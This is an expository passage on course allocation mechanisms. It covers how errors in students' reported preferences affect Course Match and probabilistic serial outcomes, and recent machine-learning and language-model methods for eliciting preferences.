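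The search treated students' reports as their true preferences, so its results depend on how accurate those reports are. Budish and colleagues acknowledge that students usually report their preferences through a limited interface. Some rate courses with words such as "great" or "fair", which a hand-tuned formula converts into utilities. If the formula is wrong, the search measures the incentives of students whose preferences differ from those of the real students.

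SP-L guarantees that a false report can do little better than the truth, but it does not limit how much worse a false report can do, so a student who misranks schools by mistake may lose a lot. In the two-school market under PS, a student who values A at 1 and B at 0.2 but ranks B first by mistake gives up a 1/4 chance of A for an additional 1/4 chance of B. The student's expected value falls by 0.2 in the large-market limit, so adding more students and seats does not make the mistake harmless.

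Recent work tries to reduce such errors by asking better questions. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* proposes a version of Course Match that asks each student to compare selected pairs of schedules and learns from the answers. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) uses a language model to help collect preferences and tests the approach on simulated students who make mistakes. The approach improved the average allocation even when the students made about half as many mistakes as those in Budish and Kessler's experiment and the mistakes were more than 80% less severe. The benefit in a real school will depend on whether students make the kinds of mistakes the simulator assumes and answer the extra questions carefully.
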